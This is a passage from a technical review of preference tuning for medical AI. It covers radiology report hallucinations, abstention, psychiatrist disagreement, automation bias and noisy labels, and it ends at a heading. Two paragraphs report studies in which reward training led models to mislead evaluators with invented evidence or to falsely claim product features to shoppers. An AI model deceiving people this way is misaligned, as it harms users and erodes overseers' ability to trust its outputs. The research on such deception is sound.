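Supervised training can also reduce invented comparisons if it addresses their cause. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, reasoned that a model trained on single images has to guess whenever the radiologist's report mentions a change. They trained their model with any earlier scans and reports, the reason for the examination and other context. To test it, they withheld all this context and searched the model's reports for words such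 as "unchanged" and "worsened". The share of findings sections with an invented comparison fell from 22.9% to 10.7%, and the share of impressions (the summary at the end of a report) fell from 43.8% to 25.8%.

Those reductions are only slightly smaller than DPO's on a similar measure. DPO cut the share of reports with at least one reference to an earlier scan from 52% to between 21% and 27%. The models and data differ, so we cannot tell from these studies which method is better. Kang and colleagues showed that much of the tendency to refer to earlier scans came from training a model to reproduce statements it could not check, as happened with the clinicians' edits that Jeong and colleagues studied.

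*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the habit of inventing references to the past without any training. The method compares a model's internal activations on reports with and without such references, extracts the direction in which they differ, and pushes the activations the opposite way as the model writes. For BiomedGPT, invented sentences fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, while the F1 score on disease labels rose from 0.22 to 0.32. This supports the view that the habit was masking knowledge the model already had. But the method had no effect on LLaVA-Med, which rarely showed the habit, and slightly harmed a smaller third model.

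Li and colleagues also object that training on cleaned reports removes a useful ability, since a model should mention a change when it has the earlier scan. The objection applies to DPO too, because in their pairs Banerjee and colleagues always marked the version without the comparison as preferred, whether or not the patient had an earlier scan. Doctors need the model to follow a conditional rule, which may be harder to teach. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports that preference tuning strengthens a model's dominant behaviours but can leave conditional ones fragile.

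Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, extended the idea of minimally different pairs from habits to findings. Developers often pair a radiologist's report with the model's draft, but the two also differ in wording, and training can reward the wording. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o correct the draft's findings while keeping its phrasing. They then looked for another patient's image that matched the original draft, and reversed the preference for that image:

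$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_1, y_1, y_2) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_2, y_2, y_1)$$

Each bracket lists the image, the preferred report and the rejected report. A model cannot satisfy both terms by always favouring the same report, so it has to use the images. The team reports better clinical accuracy than SFT or earlier forms of DPO on two chest X-ray datasets and one endoscopy dataset.

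### Unseen and unsaid findings

That approach works only if the model's internal representation distinguishes the two images. Suppose a scan contains a nodule that leaves no trace in that representation. One of many drafts might mention a nodule by chance, and a radiologist would prefer it. But the model represents the scan as it would a healthy one, so training on that choice makes it mention nodules more often in healthy patients too, without helping it identify which patients have them.

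However, a model that omits a finding from its report may still have detected it. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban et al., 2026) tested a general model's vision component separately by training a simple classifier on its output. The classifier identified 96% of blood cells correctly, but the full model chose the right answer only 13% of the time on the same kind of image. A version with extensive medical SFT reached 76%. For tissue images, the vision component itself limited performance, since the classifier reached 48%, compared with 72% for a specialised image model.

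Jeddi and colleagues then compared single-answer accuracy with Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is right. SFT raised both. Reinforcement learning mainly raised single-answer accuracy, and the size of the gain depended on the initial Pass@16. Reinforcement learning also did not consistently improve the vision component. When they trained a model on one type of image and tested it on a very different type, accuracy hardly changed and Pass@16 sometimes fell.

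One group of researchers suggests first measuring Pass@16, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in 16 attempts. If it is low, they use supervised fine-tuning, and they switch to reinforcement learning only once it is high enough. They followed this rule to train a medical model on 8,000 questions, which raised its average on six benchmarks from 62.2% to 64.9%. The rewards came from known answers, not human preferences, but both kinds of training depend on the model already producing some good answers to reinforce.

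Pass@16 can overstate what a model knows on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. Developers should therefore compare the result with guessing before concluding that the model has knowledge that reinforcement learning can build on.

The best evidence on reports comes from Lee, Janizek and Hong's *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026). They trained a model to write reports on chest CT scans, and a separate small network, the readout, to identify 18 findings directly from the model's visual representation. The reports had an average F1 score of 0.393, compared with 0.603 for the readout. For one patient, the model described a normal examination although the readout had detected lung nodules and calcified arteries.

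Much of this gap came from under-reporting findings. When the researchers limited the readout to the number of positive findings in the reports, its score dropped by 0.127 to 0.476. Its remaining advantage of 0.083 over the reports came from assigning findings to the right patients more often.

Lee and colleagues closed the gap with supervised training. Their improved model answers yes or no for each finding before it writes the report, and training gives extra weight to findings that are present:

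$$c = \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$$

Here $c$ is the extra weight and $\tau$ is the probability above which the model should answer yes. If a finding is worth reporting at a probability of 20%, its weight is 4. The reports then scored 0.628, the same as the new model's own readout. On the same dataset, an earlier model tuned with DPO had scored 0.477 and one trained with GRPO had scored 0.592, although these were different systems. Lee and colleagues estimated the weights with the help of an earlier version that had been through a form of reinforcement learning, so the success did not come from supervised training alone.

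A preference signal could in principle also recover findings that a model detects but doesn't report, provided that the pairs favour mentioning them. Pairs built from hospital reports often don't. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had radiologists re-examine X-rays and found that the original reports had left out 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs, 21 of 55 partly collapsed lungs and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts. Such omissions can be reasonable, since a doctor in intensive care who only wants to know whether a tube is in place may not need to hear about a mildly enlarged heart. But a pair based on that report trains the model to leave out a finding it may have detected.

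Kobayashi and colleagues treat an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent. For each finding, they create one version of a report that mentions it and one that doesn't, and train on the loss

$$R = \alpha R_p^{+} + \left(R_X^{-} - \alpha R_p^{-}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true share of patients with the finding. $R_p^{+}$ is the average loss for preferring the mention, measured on patients whose reports include the finding. $R_X^{-}$ is the average loss for preferring silence across all patients, and $\alpha R_p^{-}$ subtracts the part of it due to patients who have the finding. They report higher detection rates for several conditions. The correction needs a good estimate of $\alpha$ and assumes that omissions are random. Radiologists are more likely to omit mild cases, so the team treats each combination of severity and location as a separate finding, which makes the assumption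 more plausible.

If a model does not register a finding at all, developers have to improve its vision component. *RadJEPA* (2026) reports that four models produced better text with a different vision component, although accuracy on disease labels still depended on how well the language component used the vision component's output.

Accuracy gains from preference tuning do not contradict this. Savage and colleagues' DPO models answered more exam questions correctly, but SFT had already trained them on the correct answers, so DPO may only have made those answers easier to elicit.

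### Training a model to abstain

When a scan is inconclusive, the safest output is often to say so. Preference tuning can make this kind of abstention more likely, because an abstention can be ranked against other answers. Developers can take cases with known diagnoses and rank the model's diagnosis above an abstention when the diagnosis is right, and below it when the diagnosis is wrong.

Suppose the model's diagnosis is right in a share $p$ of the cases that look alike to it. Developers can also give extra weight $c$ to the pairs in which the diagnosis was wrong. The preference loss is then lowest when the reward gap in favour of answering is

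$$g = \log \frac{p}{c\,(1-p)}$$

With equal weights, $c$ is 1 and the gap is positive whenever $p$ is above 50%. Tuning would therefore favour a diagnosis that is right 51% of the time over an abstention. For the model to abstain when $p$ is below 75%, $c$ has to be 3. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this threshold, because it depends on somebody deciding how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than none.

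The effect of preference tuning also depends on how often the model abstains beforehand. Suppose that, on a certain kind of case, a model abstains once in 1,000 times before tuning and its diagnosis is right 40% of the time. With equal weight on right and wrong answers and $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO at its optimum multiplies the odds of answering by $(0.4/0.6)^{10}$, or about 0.017. The model still answers about 95% of the time, although it is usually wrong. Developers would do better to train it to imitate some abstentions first, so that preference tuning starts from a higher rate of abstention.

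The model must also have information about which cases it is likely to get wrong. The readout from Lee and colleagues' basic CT model ranked a scan with a given finding above one without it about 87% of the time, so that model had some of the information it would need to express doubt. The infertility model with guidelines in its prompt may have lacked such information. Even a model that has it can learn to hold back too often, as Chen and colleagues' drug models did.

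### Preferences with reasons attached

In an ordinary preference comparison, a small gain in speed can count as much as an avoided accident. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a reason to the preference makes a system safer. The system drove a car in a racing game and had to cover as much track as possible while staying off the grass.

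The team first trained a simulator on recordings of the game, so that the car could make mistakes in simulation. A person drove in the simulator for about five minutes and then judged 500 pairs of short clips. A reward model was trained on these judgements, and the car planned its actions to maximise the predicted reward.

With plain preferences, the person only chose the better clip. With "justifications", the person first marked whether each clip was safe, and this determined a label $\mu$ for the pair. If only one clip was safe, it won with a label of 1. If both were safe, the preferred clip received 0.75, and if neither was, the pair counted as a tie at 0.5. Training minimised

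$$-\mu \log \sigma(d) - (1-\mu)\log \sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the winning clip's predicted reward minus the other's. At a label of 0.75 the loss is lowest when $d$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so training stops widening the gap there. At a label of 1 it keeps pushing the clips apart, which gives safety priority over speed.

Plain preferences taught the car to drive well, but they had no obvious effect on how much it drove on the grass compared with a simpler method in which the person rated single moments as good, neutral or unsafe. When the person also justified their preferences, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but it covered less track. Justifications added less than a second to each comparison.

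The "reason" in this experiment was just a yes-or-no safety mark. It probably worked by changing priorities, since only the version with justifications gave safety more weight than progress. People giving plain preferences were also meant to favour clips in which the car stayed on the road. The simpler method marked unsafe moments explicitly, but subtracted only 1 point for them and added 10 for new track.

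Setting priorities among several dangers was harder. In a version of the game with potholes and other cars, lowering the weight on grass made the car avoid the obstacles but leave the road more often. Lowering the weight on collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

The evidence is limited to a game, with ten test drives per model and one person giving most of the judgements. The method also depended on accurate safety marks. The car still stayed off the grass when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but the safety benefit collapsed when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip.

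### How far tuning reaches each kind of failure

The table ranks the four kinds of failure from the one that preference tuning reaches best to the one it reaches least.

| Kind of failure | How well preference tuning reaches it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted habit | Well, though it may also suppress the behaviour where it is appropriate | Pairs that isolate the habit, and a check on the rest of the output |
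| Misplaced confidence | Only with a suitable reward; ordinary tuning can make it worse | A cost for wrong answers, and some internal sign of doubt |
| Missing knowledge or misperception | Partly for findings the model registers but leaves out, hardly at all for those it doesn't register | Pairs that favour mentioning real findings; otherwise new data or better vision |
| Breakdown in rare cases | Poorly, on limited evidence | Whether the case resembles the training data |

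Developers can often find out which kind of failure a model has before collecting preference comparisons. They can sample several answers to see whether the correct one ever appears, and read out the model's internal representations to see whether they encode the finding.

The last row is the least certain, because none of these studies was designed to test rare dangers. The racing car is a small example of how a learned preference can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass.

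## Whether experts agree enough to teach a model

Preference pairs can remove an unwanted habit only if the experts who choose between outputs agree on what is unwanted. They usually agree when there is a firm answer. In the study by Savage and colleagues, physicians who graded models' exam answers against the official key agreed with each other 97.2% of the time, compared with a little over half the time expected from random marking in the same proportions. The two specialists in the infertility study had no key, and their agreement was hardly better than chance on one measure. Experts judging replies to someone who mentions suicide also have no key.

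### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested how much qualified experts agree about such replies. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users on topics including suicide, psychosis, addiction, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and practising together. Each then scored all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

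The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between raters and from inconsistent scoring. A value of 1 means that all raters give the same response the same score, while a value near 0 means that scores depend very little on the response being rated. A common guideline treats values below 0.40 as poor and those of 0.75 or more as excellent.

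The correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. It was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly the response explained the limits of an AI's role and when to seek professional help. Across all the factors it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses.

Disagreement was among the highest on topics where errors are most dangerous. Jafari and colleagues measured how far each score lay from the average of the three. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The average distance was 0.602 for responses about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. It was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461.

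These distances are modest, and the correlations are low partly because most responses scored well, which left little real difference to detect. But preference tuning faces the same difficulty, since both outputs in a pair often come from the same model. Disagreement also varied by model and was highest for GPT-5 on boundaries and Grok-4 on empathy, so agreement measured on one model may not hold for the next.

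### Three ideas of a good response

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different idea of good care. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. Expert B thought that a safe but cold reply could also fail, because the person might close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another, and that an AI doesn't know how isolated a user is or what help is available to them. The average scores they gave were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

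The experts differed most on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 (92%). A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better instructions would not remove it. The boundaries scores support this conclusion, since giving 92% of responses the same score is unlikely to be an accident. But the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. It defined a 4 as clearly stating the AI's role and giving a referral where needed, and a 2 as giving no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A response with a referral but no disclaimer fits neither definition, so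 A and C each had to decide whether to base the score on the referral or the missing disclaimer.

In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 for severity or likelihood of harm means no foreseeable harm, yet they take C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. C either saw the least danger of the three or misread the scale, which would be an ordinary error rather than a difference in outlook.

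Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot fully distinguish a psychiatrist's settled views from inconsistent rating. All three trained in the United States, and they judged single replies without any follow-up conversation. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur and call for replication with other panels.

### What averaging can repair

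The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to average more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, predicts the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ raters from the reliability $R$ of one:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Averaging several ratings tends to cancel random errors while keeping real differences between responses. With $R$ at 0.269, the average of three raters has a reliability of $0.807/1.538$, or 0.525. Setting $R_k$ to 0.75 and solving for the number of raters gives $k = 3(1-R)/R$. This is 8.15 when $R$ is 0.269, so nine psychiatrists would have to rate every response to reach 0.75. The table applies the formula to each factor.

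| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
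| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| All factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 9 |

Hiring 32 psychiatrists would be expensive, but a large company could do it. The bigger problem is that the formula assumes raters share a standard and treats their differences as errors. Suppose half of all psychiatrists apply C's rule and give a certain response a 2, while the other half apply A's and give it a 4. With a thousand raters, the average will be very close to 3. In the rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction, and neither group thinks that describes the response.

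Tuning on preference pairs gives a different result because it amplifies the majority view. Suppose 60% of experts prefer a reply that includes a reminder that it comes from an AI, and the untuned model includes one half the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, DPO at its optimum would make the model include it 98% of the time, so the other 40% of experts would have almost no influence. The choice of panel therefore matters a great deal, since a panel of three experts drawn at random from this profession has a 35% chance of having a majority for the less common view. A larger panel reduces that risk, but the majority may still be wrong.

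Comparisons remove one source of disagreement. If C were one point stricter than A on every reply, both would still choose the same reply from any pair, but the intraclass correlation would count the difference as disagreement. The study may therefore overstate how much disagreement would affect preference tuning on some factors. It probably doesn't on boundaries, where C's scores would tie for about 85% of randomly chosen pairs.

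### Errors that experts miss

Even experts who share the same values may be unable to tell from the text which answer is right. Their agreement then doesn't show that the answer is right, because they may all have missed the same error.

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

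If three reviewers each independently miss two thirds of errors, a majority vote misses 74% of them, which is worse than relying on one reviewer. If a single objection is enough to stop a draft, only 30% of errors get through, but there are more false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. With three such reviewers acting independently, 27% of correct outputs would draw at least one objection. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the single-objection rule would catch fewer errors than these figures suggest.

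Training people to use AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course covering how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The group given sound suggestions scored 84.9%, while the group given suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

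Experts also defer to a bare label, so fluent writing doesn't fully explain their deference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a category they believed an AI had suggested. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

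Preference tuning can make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, although the model was barely more accurate. It had got better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping its argument consistent. When the team used the true answers as the training signal instead, the model misled people far less often. The model is old and the evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, so the size of the effect may not be the same for clinicians judging current models.

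None of these experiments asked experts to choose between two outputs. Experts may spot a wrong answer more easily next to a right one, but comparing two outputs won't reveal an error that both contain.

Some forms of help improve experts' judgement. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in half the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce deference to it and can increase trust in wrong advice.

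Leaving all the judging to another model can be worse than relying on people. *CLExEval* (2026) gave two small AI judges (eight billion parameters each) answers that human reviewers had identified as clinical failures. One approved all 138 it judged, and the other approved 126 of 142. Polished communication may have misled them. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, scored 0.881 for communication on cases where its diagnostic precision was only 0.453.

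### Results that appear later

Sometimes the quality of a reply depends on what the person does next, so the text contains no error to find. Expert A gave the example of telling someone "you're doing fine", which may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Even a careful rater cannot see this effect when scoring the reply straight away.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effects of training on immediate reactions in a simpler setting. Their chatbot advised simulated shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and couldn't see the product details. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations.

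Training the chatbot with RLHF on these immediate choices steadily raised satisfaction, but the real benefit fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better on average to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Liang and colleagues then simulated the result of each purchase and showed it to the judge before the judge chose, and satisfaction and real benefit rose together. In a study with human participants, the models trained this way also gave people more benefit and satisfaction.

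The method works because the chatbot can't influence the simulated result by making the shopper more optimistic. Medicine lacks an equally good simulator. A simulated patient would be no more reliable than the assumptions behind it. Checking whether a television has an 8K screen is easy, but even clinicians predict suicide poorly, and Expert A put their accuracy at 54%.

### Narrower questions and written rules

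Experts agree more when they answer narrower questions, and there is good evidence for this even on suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk. Three clinicians read each conversation and completed a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Fixed rules then used their answers to rate each of five aspects of safety as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

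Agreement reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues scored 0.147 overall on the same measure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the scales and conversations differed. The six clinicians who reached 0.77 also all worked for one company, Spring Health, which may have given them shared habits, and they received feedback between batches. Still, the gap is so large that the written rules probably account for much of it.

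The rules also cover the question that divided A and C. If a chatbot fails to remind users that it is an AI, the form rates this as suboptimal with low potential for harm. Clinicians then have to agree only on whether the reminder is there, not on how much it matters, because that was decided when the form was written. Bentley and colleagues consulted outside clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts, but a written protocol still only moves a conflict of values to an earlier stage.

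All three clinicians gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases. When two of them differed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm, which made up 27.5% of disagreements. This is partly because the scoring rules base the rating on the most serious item, so a dispute over one item can move a case from the best category to the worst.

Written rules also make it easier to replace clinicians with language models as raters. Four models used the same form, and their agreement with the clinicians' majority view ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. However, they recognised only 77% to 85% of the behaviour the majority considered highly harmful. A developer who used one of them to label preference pairs would therefore train on some harmful replies marked as acceptable.

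### Settling the disagreement or keeping it

Experts could also discuss the cases they disagree on until they reach a joint decision, which is called adjudication. Jafari and colleagues doubt this would help. They argue that long discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Expert B made a similar point: "There's no blood test for a good response."

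They did not test adjudication, and their argument is strongest where values differ. If one expert notices a wrong dose that the others missed, discussion should work better than a vote because that expert can point out the error. Bentley and colleagues tried a lighter version, giving general feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Agreement was 0.81 after the first batch and 0.77 after all three, so the feedback didn't raise it, although agreement might have fallen further without it.

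Jafari and colleagues suggest preserving the disagreement by having experts state their clinical outlook before rating, so that developers can store scores by outlook instead of averaging them. A method called jury learning goes further. It trains a model to predict how individual raters would judge an output, and developers then choose whose judgements should count. A crisis line could openly choose the outlook that suits its callers. The choice is harder for developers of a general chatbot, who can't be sure whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

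There is little evidence yet on how well such methods work with real experts. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined scores from ten AI judges to predict the preferences of 14 simulated people, including a professor, a student and a child. Their system explained 69.5% of the variation in the average preference, but only 57.5% when one randomly chosen person scored each example. When trained on one person at a time, it explained between 44.2% (the child) and 69.3% (the student), so some individuals' preferences were almost as easy to learn as the average. A language model played all 14 people, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with psychiatrists.

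Developers can make use of expert disagreement without a new training method. Jafari and colleagues recommend having a human handle the kinds of case that experts disagree on most, or having the model respond to them more cautiously. Developers can also label a pair of replies as a tie when experts split over values, which keeps the relative odds of the two replies the same as in the reference model. This avoids imposing a narrow majority's view on every user, but it also preserves any tendency the reference model had to favour one reply.

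## Data quality against model size

A hospital or carmaker with a limited budget must choose between better comparisons and a larger model. The usual argument for better comparisons starts with a 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues. They reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The preference held even when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions.

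### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

GPT-3 was trained to continue text from the internet, so it often didn't attempt the task a user had set. Fine-tuning corrected much of this. Raters usually prefer a model that attempts the task to one that doesn't, regardless of model size, but their preference doesn't show how often the attempts are wrong.

The study's other results show why preference is a poor measure of reliability. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Raters prioritised helpfulness when they labelled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They also marked outputs that gave harmful advice, which matter most in safety-critical work, but these were too rare to show a significant difference between models.

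The study's comparison of models of equal size gives better evidence about data. The team fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. A version trained only to imitate example answers, using about 13,000 prompts, also did slightly better than the FLAN and T0 models. The smaller dataset was more useful because it matched the work customers wanted done, which was mostly open-ended writing, while the public collections favoured tasks that are easy to score, such as classification.

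### How wrong labels weaken training

Suppose experts prefer the right answer in 95% of comparisons, but slips, fatigue or a faulty AI judge then flip 20% of the labels at random. If $p$ is the experts' true rate and $\epsilon$ is the share of flipped labels, the rate in the training data is

$$p' = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon$$

If 20% of labels are flipped, a 95% preference appears in the data as $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2$, or 77%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, to $\log(0.77/0.23)$, or 1.21. With $\beta$ at 1, the first gap would lower a 5% failure rate to 0.28%, but the second would lower it only to 1.5%. A larger model doesn't fix this, because it learns from the same weakened preference.

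A noise rate of 20% is realistic. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, as would happen if each rater independently departed from a shared view in about 16% of comparisons.

Reward models predict preferences poorly partly for reasons other than noise. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on a public preference dataset from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple features, such as the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the score to as much as 0.84. Since those features can be computed from the text, the models had missed patterns already in their data.

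Collecting more comparisons only partly compensates for randomly flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect a weak preference as clearly as with correct labels. The flips also make a 95% preference appear as 77%. More data makes the 77% estimate more precise, but the developer can recover the 95% only by knowing the flip rate and correcting for it.

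Label errors are more dangerous when they cluster in one kind of case. An average error rate of 20% could mean that no labels are wrong in three quarters of cases and 80% are wrong in the rest. In that quarter, the data would favour the right answer only 23% of the time, and tuning would make the wrong answer more likely. This can happen when raters all miss the same error, or when a panel happens to favour one side of a disagreement between experts.

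### Training methods that allow for noise

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) measured how flipped preferences affect DPO. They trained a small general model on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,000 preference pairs, and compared its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Flipping 30% of the preferences lowered the model's win rate from 43.8% to 36.2% when an AI judge chose the winner. When a reward model chose, the win rate fell only from 29.8% to 28.2%. With 60% flipped, so that the data favoured the wrong answer, the two win rates fell to 27.0% and 21.8%.

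Their own method, DPO-PRO, makes training more cautious about doubtful pairs. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the chance that people prefer the first output to the second. It then assumes that the estimate could be wrong by up to

$$\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

in whichever direction goes against the model's current leaning. The constant $\rho$ sets the amount of caution. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and the model already leans towards the first output. An estimate of 95% drops to 88%, which is still a strong preference. An estimate of 60% drops to about 45%, so the pair now pushes the model back towards indifference.

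On UltraFeedback, DPO-PRO did better than DPO when 60% of preferences were flipped, but slightly worse on both win rates when 30% were flipped. According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO did better at every noise level when a reward model was the judge, but the paper's table contradicts this.

Kim and colleagues also tried a public health task based on data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends preventive care messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week, so the model had to turn a stated priority, such as favouring young women on low incomes, into a formula for deciding whom to call. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 55.0% to 45.0%, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. Such a large improvement with corrupted data is odd. Chance may explain part of it, or the chosen $\rho$ may have made the method too cautious on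 clean data. An AI judge also supplied both the training preferences and the final grades, so this is weak evidence that the method would help real health workers.

DPO-PRO also needs an estimate of how doubtful each pair is, taken from several people's votes or an AI judge's stated probabilities. With a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the allowance for error is zero, and the method becomes ordinary DPO. A hospital that can afford only one expert opinion per pair would have to soften every label by the same amount, without identifying which pairs are doubtful.

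### A fifth of the X-rays

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, tested whether a developer could use less data by choosing it well. They fine-tuned a general model with three billion parameters on chest X-ray reports, then trained it with a version of GRPO that gives extra weight to clinically important words. They call the full method DEER.

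The method selects training cases by measuring how much the fine-tuned model's diagnoses vary. The model writes ten reports on each X-ray, and CheXbert checks which of 14 labels each report contains. For each label, the method calculates the standard deviation across the ten reports, which is 0.5 for a finding that appears in five of them and 0 for one that appears in all or none. It adds up the 14 standard deviations, ranks the X-rays by this sum, and samples them with probability proportional to $1/\log(r+1)$, where $r$ is the rank. This selection step needs no reference reports, although the training reward does.

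The idea suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores. Such groups made up 35.5% of the full dataset and 16.9% of the selected part. The published formula seems too weak to explain this drop. Among 270,790 training cases, it makes the middle-ranked case only about 6% more likely to be selected than the last. The team may have favoured high-ranked cases more strongly than the paper describes.

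DEER reached a CheXbert F1 score of 0.516 when trained on a selected 20% of the data, the same as with all of it. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.502 when trained on a random 20% and 0.507 on the full set, so less data was enough mostly because much of the full set was redundant. The selected 20% matched the full set only on CheXbert F1, which was also the main training reward. It did worse on other measures of clinical content, with GREEN falling from 0.311 to 0.258 and RadGraph-F1 from 0.289 to 0.231.

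### Small reward models with better data

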